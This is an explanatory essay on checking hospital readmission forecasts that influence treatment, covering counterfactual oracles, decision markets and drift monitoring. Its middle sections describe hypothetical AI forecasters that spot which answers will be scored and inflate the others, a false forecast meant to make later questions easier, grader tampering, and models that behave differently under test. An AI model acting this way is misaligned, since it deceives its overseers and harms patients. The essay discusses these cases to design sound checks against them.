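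Sperrin and colleagues used the weighting method of Keogh and van Geloven as an independent check. It made one of their models look miscalibrated, consistently in the same direction. But a few people had very large weights, and the effective sample size was a small fraction of the nominal one. When the researchers used the same assumptions to estimate the effects of the treatments, some effects were reversed, which suggests that people were treated for reasons the data didn't record. They conclude that their data supported neither of the method's main assumptions and that non-circular evaluation "remains challenging". Neither the apparent miscalibration nor the model's success in the other test is therefore good evidence about its accuracy.

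One of their checks doesn't require outcome data. A forecast of risk without treatment should stay the same when only the treatment has changed. They give the example of a 65-year-old woman whose risk without blood-pressure drugs is 17.25% according to a conventional model. She starts the drugs, her blood pressure falls, and three months later the same model puts her risk without them at 14.96%. The estimate fell because the model used the blood pressure that the drugs had lowered, even though it was estimating her risk without them. A version that keeps using her blood pressure from before treatment gives 17.54% both times. That figure could still be wrong, but the conventional model must be wrong on at least one of the two dates.

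### Testing the method on questions with known answers

The reversed drug effects exposed a problem because doctors already knew roughly what the drugs do. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) recommends tests in which the right answer is zero.

In a *global null analysis*, the analyst invents a treatment that has no effect. The hospital could label some of its unvisited low-risk patients "visited", applying the label more often to those who are older or have more diagnoses. The baseline outcomes of all these patients are on record, so the hospital can check whether weighting the patients without the label reproduces the readmission rate of the whole group. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the weights or the software. But the analyst chose the labels using recorded features, so the test can't detect whether the real visits depended on unrecorded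 reasons.

A *negative control* is a real treatment that experts know to be ineffective. It can reveal hidden reasons if staff chose who got it the same way they choose who gets the treatment under study. Cancelled visits would work well as a negative control for the hospital. Suppose nurses book visits for 90% of high-risk patients as usual, and snow cancels 60 of the visits. A booking alone doesn't affect anyone's health, so without hidden reasons these 60 patients should return about as often as similar patients the nurses didn't book. If 25 of the 60 return (42%), compared with 25% of the patients who weren't booked, the nurses evidently knew something about the patients' risk that wasn't recorded.

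The snow also makes it possible to estimate the missing number. The 42% estimates what visited patients' risk would have been without a visit. Combining it with the 25% for skipped patients gives 0.9 × 42% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 40%. With 60 patients, this estimate has a large margin of error, around 11 points either side. It is also biased if snow mostly cuts off remote villages whose residents are frailer, or if nurses phone the patients they can't reach.

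Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a control that staff assign for unrelated reasons will show no difference, however much staff know about the patients they visit. Tjandra and colleagues do not consider any of these checks a substitute for a randomised trial, and they advise treating estimates from observational records as hypotheses.

### Choosing a method, or reporting a range

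The hospital should first decide how large an error in the forecast would matter. Suppose a visit is worth its cost for anyone whose baseline risk is above 25%. An auditor can then start from the widest range and narrow it with whatever the records support:

1. Where nobody acted on a kind of case, use the recorded outcomes, and report the result for those cases only.
2. Where several teams received similar cases, use the limits from their unvisited patients. Extrapolate beyond the most lenient team only with evidence that the teams choose patients equally well.
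3. Where one team used its own judgement, report how strong hidden reasons would have to be to change the verdict, and ask the team whether that is believable.
4. Where a rule acted on every case, check the forecasts up to the cut-off. Above it, use a range of effects from trials that the developers did not use to build the forecast.

A negative control is worth running in any of these situations if a suitable one exists. A single figure is justified only when every assumption behind it has independent support. Otherwise the auditor should report the range and state how much each assumption narrowed it.

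A range may be enough to act on. If trials elsewhere show that visits prevent between 40% and 60% of readmissions, the high-risk patients' risk without visits is between 33% and 50%. Visiting them is worthwhile anywhere in that range, although the forecast of 40% could still be several points off. If no trial exists, their risk without visits could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the hospital should record the 40% forecast as unchecked until it leaves some of those patients unvisited, preferably chosen at random.

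## Forecasters that can anticipate the check

Choosing at random which patients' forecasts to withhold makes those patients similar to the rest. But the scores on the withheld forecasts measure the accuracy of the released ones only if the forecaster would have given each patient the same forecast whether or not it was going to be withheld.

This is automatic with a fixed formula like the Public Safety Assessment. It is less certain with an expert whose pay depends on her scores, or with an AI system that has learned how people respond to its answers. Saying that such a system *cares* about a result means only that it tends to give answers that bring the result about.

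### Knowing which answers count

Suppose the hospital withholds forecasts for patients whose record numbers end in 00, 20, 40, 60 or 80, and the system has access to the record numbers. The vendor earns a fee for each home visit and has trained the system to raise the vendor's income. For high-risk patients, the system forecasts a 40% chance of returning to hospital if their record numbers have those endings and 60% if they don't. About 40% of the high-risk patients whose forecasts were withheld return to hospital, so the forecasts pass the check, although the ones that nurses read are 20 points too high.

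Storing the forecasts before an unpredictable draw closes this loophole, for the reason Christiano gives on Arbital, but only for cases included in the draw. If the hospital never withholds forecasts for patients with heart failure, the system can learn that those forecasts never count toward its score. Good scores on other patients are then no evidence that its forecasts for heart failure patients are accurate.

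A late draw also doesn't remove the vendor's motive to exaggerate. Raising a correct forecast of 40% to 60% adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score for a patient whose forecast is withheld. If the hospital scores one forecast in twenty, that averages only 0.002 per patient. If the contract penalises those 0.002 points by less than the vendor earns from extra visits, the vendor profits by exaggerating every patient's forecast. The hospital would at least find out, because the withheld forecasts would be inflated too.

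### Caring about later answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that their oracle optimizes only its reward for the current question. If it also optimized its reward for later questions, it could gain when people read its answers, because those answers can make later questions easier.

Suppose a company's shares trade at 10, and an oracle can forecast each day's closing price with an expected squared error of 1. If investors read a forecast of zero, they panic, the company fails and its shares are worthless from then on. The developers score a random 5% of answers, and investors read only the other 95%. Forecasting zero is a bad choice for an oracle that minimizes only today's penalty, since it raises the expected penalty from 0.05 to about 5. But over today and the next 250 trading days, the total expected penalty is about 12.6 if every forecast is honest and about 5.7 if the oracle makes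 a single false forecast of zero today. The second total is lower because there is a 95% chance that investors read the false forecast, and the oracle can then predict the share price without error every day.

A late draw does not help here, because the oracle gains whenever the answer is released, even if it could not tell in advance that it would be. Armstrong and O'Rourke have the same worry about their other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which may choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe. If its reward covered many questions, it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

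### When people read somebody else's forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a withheld question to a second oracle because of how they reward the first. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second oracles' answers stay hidden. Users want to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of the quantity F if nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle's reward depends only on E₁, so its best answer is E(F | E₁), which accounts for the chance that people will read the second oracle's answer.

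A hospital with two vendors could run into this by accident. Suppose each vendor withholds a random 5% of its forecasts, using its own draw. Nurses visit 90% of high-risk patients if they see either forecast, and nobody if they see neither. When the first vendor's forecast is hidden, nurses still see the other one 95% of the time, so the readmission rate is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 22% = 22.9%.

A system that forecasts 22.9% will look perfectly calibrated on the cases where its own forecast is withheld, although the risk when nobody sees a forecast is 40%. Both vendors' forecasts are hidden for only about five of the 2,000 high-risk patients. If the vendors used the same random draw to decide which forecasts to withhold, both would be hidden for about 100.

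One participant in the alignment forums' discussion of oracles raised the same worry about organisations that each build an oracle to predict the stock market. Unless they coordinate their draws, each oracle learns from cases that the others' answers have influenced. Another participant vaguely agreed but wanted a specific example. The companies in Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation can supply one. A company that would earn 6 with its forecast hidden earns 4.2 plus 60% of any forecast that people read. Suppose two similar oracles forecast its profit, each with its own 5% draw. When one answer is hidden, people read the other oracle's forecast, p, 95% of the time. Both oracles are then accurate on their own hidden answers if

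p = 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × (4.2 + 0.6p),

which gives a p of about 10. This is close to 10.5, the forecast that comes true when announced, and far from the 6 that both were supposed to report. Each oracle has learned only from its own unread answers, yet the design has almost completely failed. With a shared draw, both would forecast 6.

Some questions are safe to ask twice. For example, if a student will pass an exam unless somebody tells her she will fail, both oracles can truthfully forecast a pass. But there is little reason to ask a second time, because a user who wants to see more answers can lower the probability of withholding them.

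### Would ordinary training produce a suitable oracle?

The counterfactual oracle is safe only if training produces a system whose only goal is a good score on the current question. Researchers disputed this in the comments on Wei Dai's 2019 post. Alex Turner objected that the outcome used for scoring comes from the real world, which the oracle's answer can affect. Developers who rely on the grading system being hard to break into are still running an oracle that looks for ways to break in. Wei Dai asked whether the risk wouldn't be much smaller if the answer just sat in storage until a simple program measured its distance from the recorded outcome.

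Christiano replied that *gradient descent*, the standard training method, would not push a system towards tampering with the grader. Gradient descent adjusts a model slightly after each scored case, in the direction that would have reduced its error. He thought the worry belonged under *inner alignment*, the problem of whether a trained system pursues what its training rewards.

Wei Dai then explained that scores alone cannot distinguish a system that tries to be accurate from one that tries to get a good mark from the grader, because the two behave identically until there is an opportunity to tamper. Even the system that tries to be accurate might change the outcome to match its answer. Developers need a system that minimises its error while treating the outcome as something it cannot influence, even when it can. Wei Dai thought this a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

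The commenters also discussed whether training could favour a model that influences its later cases. One of them, Ofer, imagined a training method that scrambles a model whenever it fails and leaves it unchanged whenever it succeeds. Over time, the surviving model will probably be one that secures its own future successes. Wei Dai answered that gradient descent corrects errors on the current case, so it should remove any habit of sacrificing accuracy now for easier questions later. Ofer accepted this for gradient descent but thought that evolutionary methods might still have the problem. Christiano added that most algorithms in use are known to optimise each training episode separately, at least roughly, though he knew of no mechanical test for this.

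Evan Hubinger was less reassured, because even if training does not reward concern for later cases, systems with that concern may be simpler or easier for training to find. Many AI systems learn to value later steps within an episode, and if real-world episodes are not clearly separated, a system may also value steps in later episodes. Wei Dai had been thinking of a simpler forecaster that makes one prediction per episode and has no later steps to value.

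The argument about gradient descent gives good reason to expect that scored forecasts alone will not teach a system to plan ahead. But it rests on reasoning, not experiments, and training rarely corrects a habit that seldom appears in scored cases. A forecaster may also have acquired other aims before it made any forecasts. Bengio and colleagues warn that systems trained to predict human text may learn to imitate human drives, and that further training on people's approval rewards answers for their effect on the reader.

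Participants elsewhere on the forums raised the more practical objection that this scheme could make learning very slow or confused. The oracle gets a reward of zero for every answer people read, and under a squared-error penalty zero is also the best possible score. If 5% of answers are drawn to be hidden and scored, the oracle gets on average 19 perfect scores, whatever it said, for each real one. This does not change which answer is best on average, and a simple remedy is to skip the training step for answers that people read.

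### Paying for forecasts of every option

When forecasts give a patient's risk both with and without a visit, they influence whether the nurses visit, and therefore which of the two forecasts the hospital can score.

In a hypothetical hospital, patients have a 90% risk of readmission without a nurse's visit and a 60% risk with one. Nurses choose the option with the lower forecast, and the hospital scores only that forecast. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster falsely claims that a visit would raise the risk to 95%, the nurses don't visit, the hospital scores the correct forecast of 90%, and the expected score improves to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An auditor would find the forecaster perfectly calibrated, even though 30 more patients in every 100 would return to hospital than under honest forecasts.

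Othman and Sandholm were the first to formalise this problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with a *decision market*, where experts take turns revising public forecasts for each option and earn money for improving them. In the example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, depending on which is forecast to be more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she did not improve the wind forecast. If she reports 1/3 for solar but falsely reports zero for wind, the company chooses solar and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point.

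Their remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide the score by that chance. Let R(a) be the probability of choosing option a, and L(a) the expected penalty for its forecast. The expected total is then

R(visit) × L(visit) / R(visit) + R(no visit) × L(no visit) / R(no visit) = L(visit) + L(no visit).

The probabilities cancel, as in inverse-propensity weighting, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice and does best by giving its honest forecast for both options. The table compares the expected penalties when nurses always take the option with the lower forecast and when they take it 99% of the time.

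| | Honest: 60% with a visit | False: 95% with a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the lower forecast | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Take it 99% of the time, plain score | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Take it 99% of the time, score divided by probability | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Randomising barely changes the incentive unless the hospital also adjusts the score. The adjustment increases the penalty for the false claim because nurses test it 1% of the time and each test counts 100 times.

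The resulting score is very erratic. An honest forecaster usually gets a penalty between 0.16 and 0.36. But one time in a thousand, the nurses skip a visit they would normally make, the patient stays well anyway, and the penalty is 0.81 × 100 = 81. Over 100 patients, the average penalty has a standard error of about 0.26, roughly twice the 0.12 that the false claim adds to the average penalty. The result also assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average score. A cautious expert might lower her 90% forecast to 80% to cut the worst penalty from 81 to 64, and a vendor paid by the visit has a financial interest that the score does not account for.

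The hospital cannot avoid this by never taking the worse option. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision market can make honesty the uniquely best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score for any given answer, so no score can induce both to be honest. They also show that the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. If the hospital could multiply scores by at most 20, it would have to give each option at least a 5% chance. It would also have to actually leave some patients unvisited when a visit is forecast to help, because a forecaster who expects the nurses to visit those patients anyway has no reason to be honest about the risk without a visit.

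*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends the guarantee to forecasts that influence the decision, if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action taken. If nurses choose rather than a lottery, the hospital has to estimate the probabilities. An unbiased estimate of the average weighted score would be enough, but the paper leaves open whether one exists.

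The 2014 paper also describes a way to avoid randomising. The decision maker can ask a single expert to recommend an option and pay her a share of the resulting profit. Her interests then match the decision maker's, so the decision maker can always follow her advice. A hospital could similarly pay an expert for each patient who stays well. It would get good recommendations, but no check on what would have happened to the visited patients without a visit.

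### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues propose a *Scientist AI* designed to have no incentive to distort its forecasts. It learns from a fixed dataset and aims to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given that data and some broad starting assumptions about how the world works. The effects of its answers must never serve as a reward, so developers also may not choose between trained versions based on how their released forecasts turned out.

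A hospital could still ask the predictor what a patient's risk would be if nurses saw a forecast of 40%, and what it would be if they saw no forecast. The patient's later outcome does not influence that training run.

The argument for honesty is that the data and starting assumptions fully determine the posterior, so it cannot also depend on a preference about what readers do. Real training only approximates the posterior, so Bengio and colleagues also bound the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar error before training, multiplied by the most that training can increase such a share. They argue that this product is small because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and nothing in the training directly favours those. But neither factor can be computed directly in practice.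 Searching for dangerous predictors could refute the claim that they are rare, but could not prove it.

None of this is evidence that the forecasts are accurate. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, an honest predictor can be wrong because its data are inadequate or its starting assumptions are poor. Suppose it learns from a hospital where the only unvisited high-risk patients lived with somebody who looked after them, but nobody recorded this. It might honestly forecast a 30% risk for all high-risk patients when the true figure is 40%. The paper's accuracy results apply in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and depend on assumptions that Bengio and colleagues defend informally. They do not verify empirically that current training methods meet the paper's requirements.

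A hospital using such a predictor would therefore still need withheld cases. Their outcomes may be added to a larger dataset for a later training run as ordinary observations, along with a record of whether nurses saw each forecast and whether they visited. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to choose between versions only by measures computed from the fixed dataset. A hospital could probably also use scores on forecasts that nobody read without bringing back the motive to influence readers, because those scores would not reward such influence.

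### What the hospital can test

The hospital can compare withheld and released forecasts on the day of the draw, before any outcomes are known. In the running example, both groups should average about 12%, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 1.3 points. The comparison would expose the system that read record numbers, because its forecasts would average 12% for withheld patients and 16% for the rest. If the hospital stores every forecast before the draw, a large difference means that somebody altered the forecasts or that the draw was predictable.

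It can also submit the same old case twice, marked once as going to the nurses and once as going into storage. Different answers would show that the system responds to the marking, provided its answers don't also vary at random. Identical answers are weaker evidence that it ignores the marking, because researchers have found that AI models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour.

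Rare distortions are much harder to catch. Suppose the system raises its forecast from 40% to 60% for 100 of the 2,000 high-risk patients. With a late draw, about five of them are among the 100 withheld high-risk patients and raise that group's average forecast by one point, far less than the sampling error of 9.6 points. If the system distorts only one forecast, there is a 95% chance that the hospital releases it. Even if the hospital withholds it, one patient's outcome can hardly show that a forecast of 60% was wrong.

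Restricting what the system can say offers some protection even if its false forecasts go undetected. A whole-number percentage carries less than seven bits of information, which is too little for a persuasive message, but a false percentage can still send a nurse to the wrong patient.

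## Tracking accuracy while reliance on the forecasts grows

A check covers the patients and staff present at the time, and both change. *Drift* is a change over time in the cases or in how their features relate to baseline outcomes. It can make forecasts inaccurate even if nobody changes the model. Users may also come to trust the model more or less. This doesn't affect its accuracy, but it changes who gets the action and therefore which outcomes a checker can see. A hospital needs a method that detects drift without being affected by changes in trust.

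### Why a passed check expires

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) followed a system that predicts which patients will miss appointments at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Its AUROC over eight months was 0.646. During heat waves, floods and storms, missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points and AUROC fell by up to 0.084. Unlike a storm, a new discharge policy may be permanent, so *Beyond P-Values* (2026) recommends reporting how long and how badly calibration was off, instead of a single calibration curve.

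Trust also varies with users' experience and profession. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system. Clinicians' willingness to engage with its alerts depended on their earlier experience of it. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a survey about another sepsis warning system, in which 30% of nurses but only 9% of providers (doctors and others who prescribe) said an alert had changed what they did.

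Staff behaviour can also affect the forecasts themselves. Noori and colleagues monitored BEACON, which warns of organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Among patients whose circulation failed within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if the last laboratory test was under two hours old and 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. The predictions partly reflected doctors' tendency to order tests for patients they worry about. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms and 60% of randomly chosen times without an alarm. The data cannot show whether the alarms prompted the extra tests, but if they did, growing trust in BEACON would also change its inputs.

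Improving the forecaster makes it harder to check. Suppose a new version splits the 2,000 patients rated 40% into 1,000 rated 70% and 1,000 rated 10%, and nurses visit 99% of those rated 70%. That leaves only ten unvisited patients for testing the 70% forecast, so the measured rate has an interval of about 28 percentage points either side.

### More visits, same forecast

Suppose nurses visit 50% of the patients rated at 40% risk in the first year and 90% in the third, because they have come to trust the system. A visit still halves the risk. The recorded readmission rate falls from 30% to 22%, and an auditor who tracked only that rate would wrongly conclude that the forecast had become eight points less accurate. It is more dangerous to miss a real loss of accuracy. If the risk without a visit rose to about 55% over the same period, the recorded rate would stay at 30%, and the forecast would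 look stable even though it had become 15 points too low.

If visits depend only on the forecast, then in both years 40% of the unvisited patients given a 40% forecast return, so tracking that group avoids the false alarm. The average return rate for all unvisited patients falls from 9.3% to 5.9% because fewer of them are high-risk, so tracking it would still produce the false alarm.

Feng and colleagues therefore track calibration at each forecast level among untreated patients. They don't estimate propensities, which helps here because weights estimated in the first year would be wrong by the third. They prove that a chart designed for outcomes nobody has influenced keeps its false-alarm rate when applied to untreated patients if either of two conditions holds.

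*Exchangeability given the forecast* is the assumption of no hidden reasons, with the forecast as the only recorded feature. It holds if nurses base their decisions on the forecast alone. If they also use other recorded features, the hospital can compare patients who have the same forecast and the same values for those features.

*Constant selection bias* allows for hidden reasons, provided that their effect stays the same. For every forecast level q, the difference

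(average Y(0) of all patients rated q) − (average outcome of untreated patients rated q)

must not change over time. The untreated patients may be healthier than the rest, but always by the same amount, so any change in their readmission rate equals the change in everyone's baseline risk. The chart then detects changes in accuracy, although it can't tell whether the forecast was right to begin with.

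This condition can hold even while visits increase. Suppose again that high-risk patients have a 50% risk if they live alone and 30% if they don't, and that nobody records who lives alone. Nurses have always visited everyone who does. As trust grows, they add visits to the others, prompted only by the forecast. The unvisited patients all live with somebody, so 30% of them return whether nurses visit 50% of the group or 90%. But the condition fails if nurses skip the healthiest patients first, as the three teams described earlier did.

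| True risk without a visit: 40% | 50% visited | 90% visited |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, as recorded (visits depend only on the forecast) | 30% | 22% |
| Unvisited, if visits depend only on the forecast | 40% | 40% |
| Unvisited, if nurses always visit those living alone | 30% | 30% |
| Unvisited, if nurses skip the healthiest first | 30% | 22% |

In the last row, the method gives the same false alarm as the recorded rate. Nurses who skip only a few patients can choose them more carefully, so a hospital should doubt the condition most when visits are increasing fastest.

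### A chart that adds up surprises

Repeated checks raise a problem of their own. A hospital that ran an ordinary 5% significance test every month would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year without any drift. Feng and colleagues instead use a *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, a tool from industrial quality control. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Fit a calibration curve to untreated patients from an initial period in which performance is unlikely to have changed.
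2. For each later untreated patient, subtract the risk on that curve from the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The curve can be refitted as data arrive, but each patient's risk must come from a curve fitted only to earlier patients.
3. Add up these differences from every possible starting date to the present, and take the largest total, ignoring its sign.
4. Simulate many histories with the same forecasts and no drift, and set an alarm limit that only a chosen share of them, such as 10%, ever cross.
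5. Raise an alarm when the real total crosses the limit.

Trying every starting date keeps years of good results from hiding a recent change. The full method can track several sums at once, so it also catches errors that go in opposite directions at different forecast levels.

For a patient rated 40%, a readmission adds 0.6 to the running sum and no readmission subtracts 0.4, so the sum has no trend while the forecast is right. If the risk without a visit rises to 50%, each unvisited patient adds 0.1 on average. An alarm limit of about 35 gives a 10% chance of a false alarm over 1,000 unvisited patients, and at the higher risk the sum reaches that limit after about 350 unvisited patients. If the hospital discharges 2,000 high-risk patients a year, reaching the limit takes about four months when nurses visit half of them and 21 months when they visit 90%.

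A chart of all recorded outcomes could also have its limit set for a 10% false-alarm rate over a year. If visits then jumped from 50% to 90%, the chart would raise a false alarm within about four months.

### How trust delays the alarm

Feng and colleagues tested the chart on simulated patients, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The actual rate was too high when the initial period was short, but approached the target with longer initial periods. In another test, doctors began to rely more heavily on the model at patient 200. A chart of the overall misclassification rate then raised far too many false alarms, while the false-alarm rate of Feng and colleagues' chart met the target.

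The researchers also compared three levels of trust in the forecasts. At the lowest, every patient had about a 50% chance of treatment, whatever her predicted risk. At the middle level, her chance of treatment equalled her predicted risk. At the highest, a patient with a predicted risk of 40% had about an 8% chance of treatment, and one with a predicted risk of 60% had about a 92% chance. The simulated drift was largest among the patients with the highest predicted risk, and alarms generally came later as trust grew. At the highest level of trust, a chart of Brier scores with inverse-propensity weights never detected the drift, even though the researchers had supplied the true propensities. The calibration chart still worked, but no better than a much slower Bayesian method that it had outperformed at lower levels of trust.

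Trust made little difference when the drift also affected the patients with the lowest predicted risk, because doctors left most of them untreated anyway. A hospital should therefore worry most about drift that affects only the patients its nurses nearly always visit.

Retraining also delays alarms. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found that continual retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients after a large shift. After a small shift, fewer than half of the runs with retraining raised an alarm, often because retraining had already corrected the model. Retraining and monitoring need separate patients, because a model trained on a patient's outcome is no longer independent of it.

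The researchers also tested the chart when selection bias was not constant. In the worst case, doctors began giving more weight to an unrecorded risk factor just as the model's calibration decayed, and the chart's power fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this case unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the model decayed. But a single event can change the patients and the doctors' habits at once, even if nobody notices that the model is failing.

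### Nausea after surgery during the pandemic

Their test on real records, from 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco, may be an example. A model trained on data from January 2018 to May 2019 predicted nausea or vomiting after anaesthesia, and patients counted as treated if they got at least two anti-nausea drugs. The first 200 patients set the starting point, monitoring began in mid-December 2019, and the alarm limit allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. The alarm came in late 2020, but according to the 2022 version, the chart had begun to climb in May.

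Feng and colleagues suggest several causes for the alarm: the pandemic changed which patients had surgery, infection affected many patients' health, and the anaesthesia department changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. If the department began leaving a different sort of patient untreated, that could trigger an alarm without any change in baseline risk. The researchers assumed that treated and untreated patients with the same forecast had the same baseline risk, but anaesthetists choose these drugs for reasons other than the forecast. The alarm therefore shows that something changed, but not that the model became less accurate.

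The researchers also retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. No alarm followed, and AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. This is weak evidence that retraining works, because monitoring started in October 2020 and the initial period already included the first months of the pandemic. The starting AUROC of 0.54 was also barely better than guessing. A calibration chart can miss this problem, because a model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated even though it cannot distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

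### Which measure to watch

A companion study uses almost the same example as this hospital. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024), a model forecasts each patient's risk of readmission within 30 days, with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. The study compares three criteria:

- **Average predictive values:** the share of flagged patients who return, and the share of unflagged patients who don't, must stay above set thresholds.
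- **Predictive values by subgroup:** the same shares must stay above thresholds within each chosen group of patients.
- **No overconfidence:** no group's forecasts may be closer to 0 or 1 than its true risk by more than a set tolerance.

The researchers tested each criterion on observational data, in which clinicians closely followed the model, and on randomised data. The randomisation was also weighted towards the option that the model recommended. If an appointment lowered a patient's forecast risk by 30 points, her chance of getting one was about 86% in the observational data and 65% in the randomised data.

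The study simulated twelve kinds of drift, all starting at patient 500. The true risks moved by 10 or 20 points, for patients with or without an appointment, and in everyone or only in a subgroup. The limits held false alarms to 10% over 4,000 patients. In the study's curves of alarms over time, checking for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful of the methods that adjusted for treatment, and its lead tended to be larger when the drift was smaller or affected fewer patients. Neither of the other two criteria was always faster. A naive chart that ignored the effect of appointments was the fastest when the drift affected everyone, because its measure had already dropped when the model went into use, but it was among the slowest in other settings.

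Randomised data led to faster alarms than observational data when the drift affected patients with an appointment, but slower alarms when it affected patients without one. The observational data included more patients without an appointment, and so contained more of the relevant outcomes. Randomisation helped the two criteria based on predictive values most, because it made their inverse-propensity weights less extreme. It made little difference to the overconfidence check, which uses no such weights.

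Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence in observational data is a reasonable choice for this case. This approach doesn't require a preliminary study to learn the propensities, and it allows them to change over time. But it assumes that the records contain whatever guided the decisions.

The simulated drift was also of a kind this criterion can detect, since it moved every affected risk towards 50% and so made the old forecasts overconfident. The check would miss drift away from 50%. If the true risk of patients rated 40% fell to 22%, their forecast would be closer to 50% than the true risk was, and the chart would not raise an alarm while nurses visited patients who needed it less. A hospital whose forecasts are mostly below 50% should also monitor ordinary calibration, which catches errors in both directions.

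### What a small random stream adds

The companion study leaves combining observational and randomised data to future work, but the running example shows what a small amount of randomised data would add. Suppose nurses visit only because of a forecast, the hospital withholds a random 5% of forecasts, and the risk without a visit rises from 40% to 50%. The table shows how long it takes to collect data on the 350 unvisited patients needed for the chart.

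| Visited, among patients whose forecast nurses see | Nothing withheld | 5% withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 21 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 17.5 years | 3 years |
| 100% | Never | 3.5 years |

The random stream hardly speeds up detection while nurses still skip many patients. It helps more as nurses come to rely on the system, because it guarantees about 100 unvisited high-risk patients a year at any level of reliance. Three years is still a long time to use a bad forecast, so a hospital that expects near-total reliance may need to withhold more.

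The stream also helps explain an alarm. If the readmission rate has changed only among the patients whom nurses skip, the likely cause is a change in the nurses' choices rather than in the forecast's accuracy. If the rate has also changed among the withheld patients, drift is more likely.

Some alarms have no lasting cause. Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM to track the gap in BEACON's AUROC between men and women. The CUSUM briefly reached 0.231, above its threshold of 0.225, and then fell back, probably because some of the 18-day periods contained few patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which proposes similar charts for random audits of medical AI, recommends responding to an alarm with a review that includes the mix of cases. Switching a system off at once may remove a safeguard that patients depend on.

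### What to log from the first day

None of these methods works if the hospital starts keeping records only after somebody doubts the forecast. Noori and colleagues propose a standard log for medical AI, called MedLog, with nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The outcomes field can include the action that staff took, but none of the nine is for propensity. For each patient, the hospital should record at least:

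- **The forecast**, with the model version and the inputs as they stood at the time. Recomputing it later with a retrained model would test a forecast that nobody used.
- **The time it was shown**, or the fact that it wasn't. A visit that a nurse booked before the forecast appeared was not a response to it. In Bern, the hospital decided to stop notifying doctors of BEACON alarms from a patient's first hour in intensive care, so the time of computation alone would not establish that anybody saw them.
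- **The viewer.** MedLog requires only the identity of the software that called the model, and a person's identity when possible. Without names, the hospital can't tell whether trust is growing or whether a withheld forecast leaked.
- **The action**, including visits that nurses booked but didn't make, and any phone call that replaced one.
- **The propensity.** For a random draw, this is the exact probability in force that day. For nurses' own decisions, the hospital should record what a later estimate will need: what they knew and how many visits they had time for.

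The probability of withholding matters as soon as it changes. Suppose the hospital withholds 10% of forecasts in one year and 2% in the next, while the high-risk patients' risk without a visit rises from 40% to 50%. It has 200 withheld high-risk patients from the first year, of whom 80 return, and 40 from the second, of whom 20 return. Pooling them gives 41.7%, because the first year supplies most of the patients. With the logged probabilities, each patient from the first year counts as 10 and each from the second as 50, and the result is the correct two-year average:

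(80 × 10 + 20 × 50) / 4,000 = 45%.

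## How many decisions to leave unmade

Whenever a hospital withholds a forecast, it risks a readmission that a nurse's visit would have prevented. In the running example, where nurses visit only because of a forecast, a high-risk patient has a 22% chance of returning if nurses see her forecast and a 40% chance if they don't. Each withheld high-risk forecast adds 0.18 expected readmissions. A withheld low-risk forecast adds 0.0025, because the patient's chance of returning rises from 4.75% to 5%. Withholding 5% of all forecasts adds 18 readmissions a year among the 100 high-risk patients whose forecasts are withheld and one among the 400 low-risk patients. These 19 readmissions are a twentieth of the 380 that the system would prevent each year if the hospital withheld no forecasts.

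To estimate a rate p to within d either side, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

withheld patients.

| What the hospital wants to know | Withheld patients | Expected extra readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rate, within 10 points | 93 | 17 |
| High-risk rate, within 5 points | 369 | 66 |
| High-risk rate, within 2 points | 2,305 | 415 |
| Low-risk rate, within 2 points | 457 | 1 |
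| Low-risk rate, within 1 point | 1,825 | 5 |

Because d is squared, halving the interval quadruples the number of patients needed. To get within 2 points, the hospital would have to hide every high-risk forecast for 14 months, and during that time it would in effect have no system to check.

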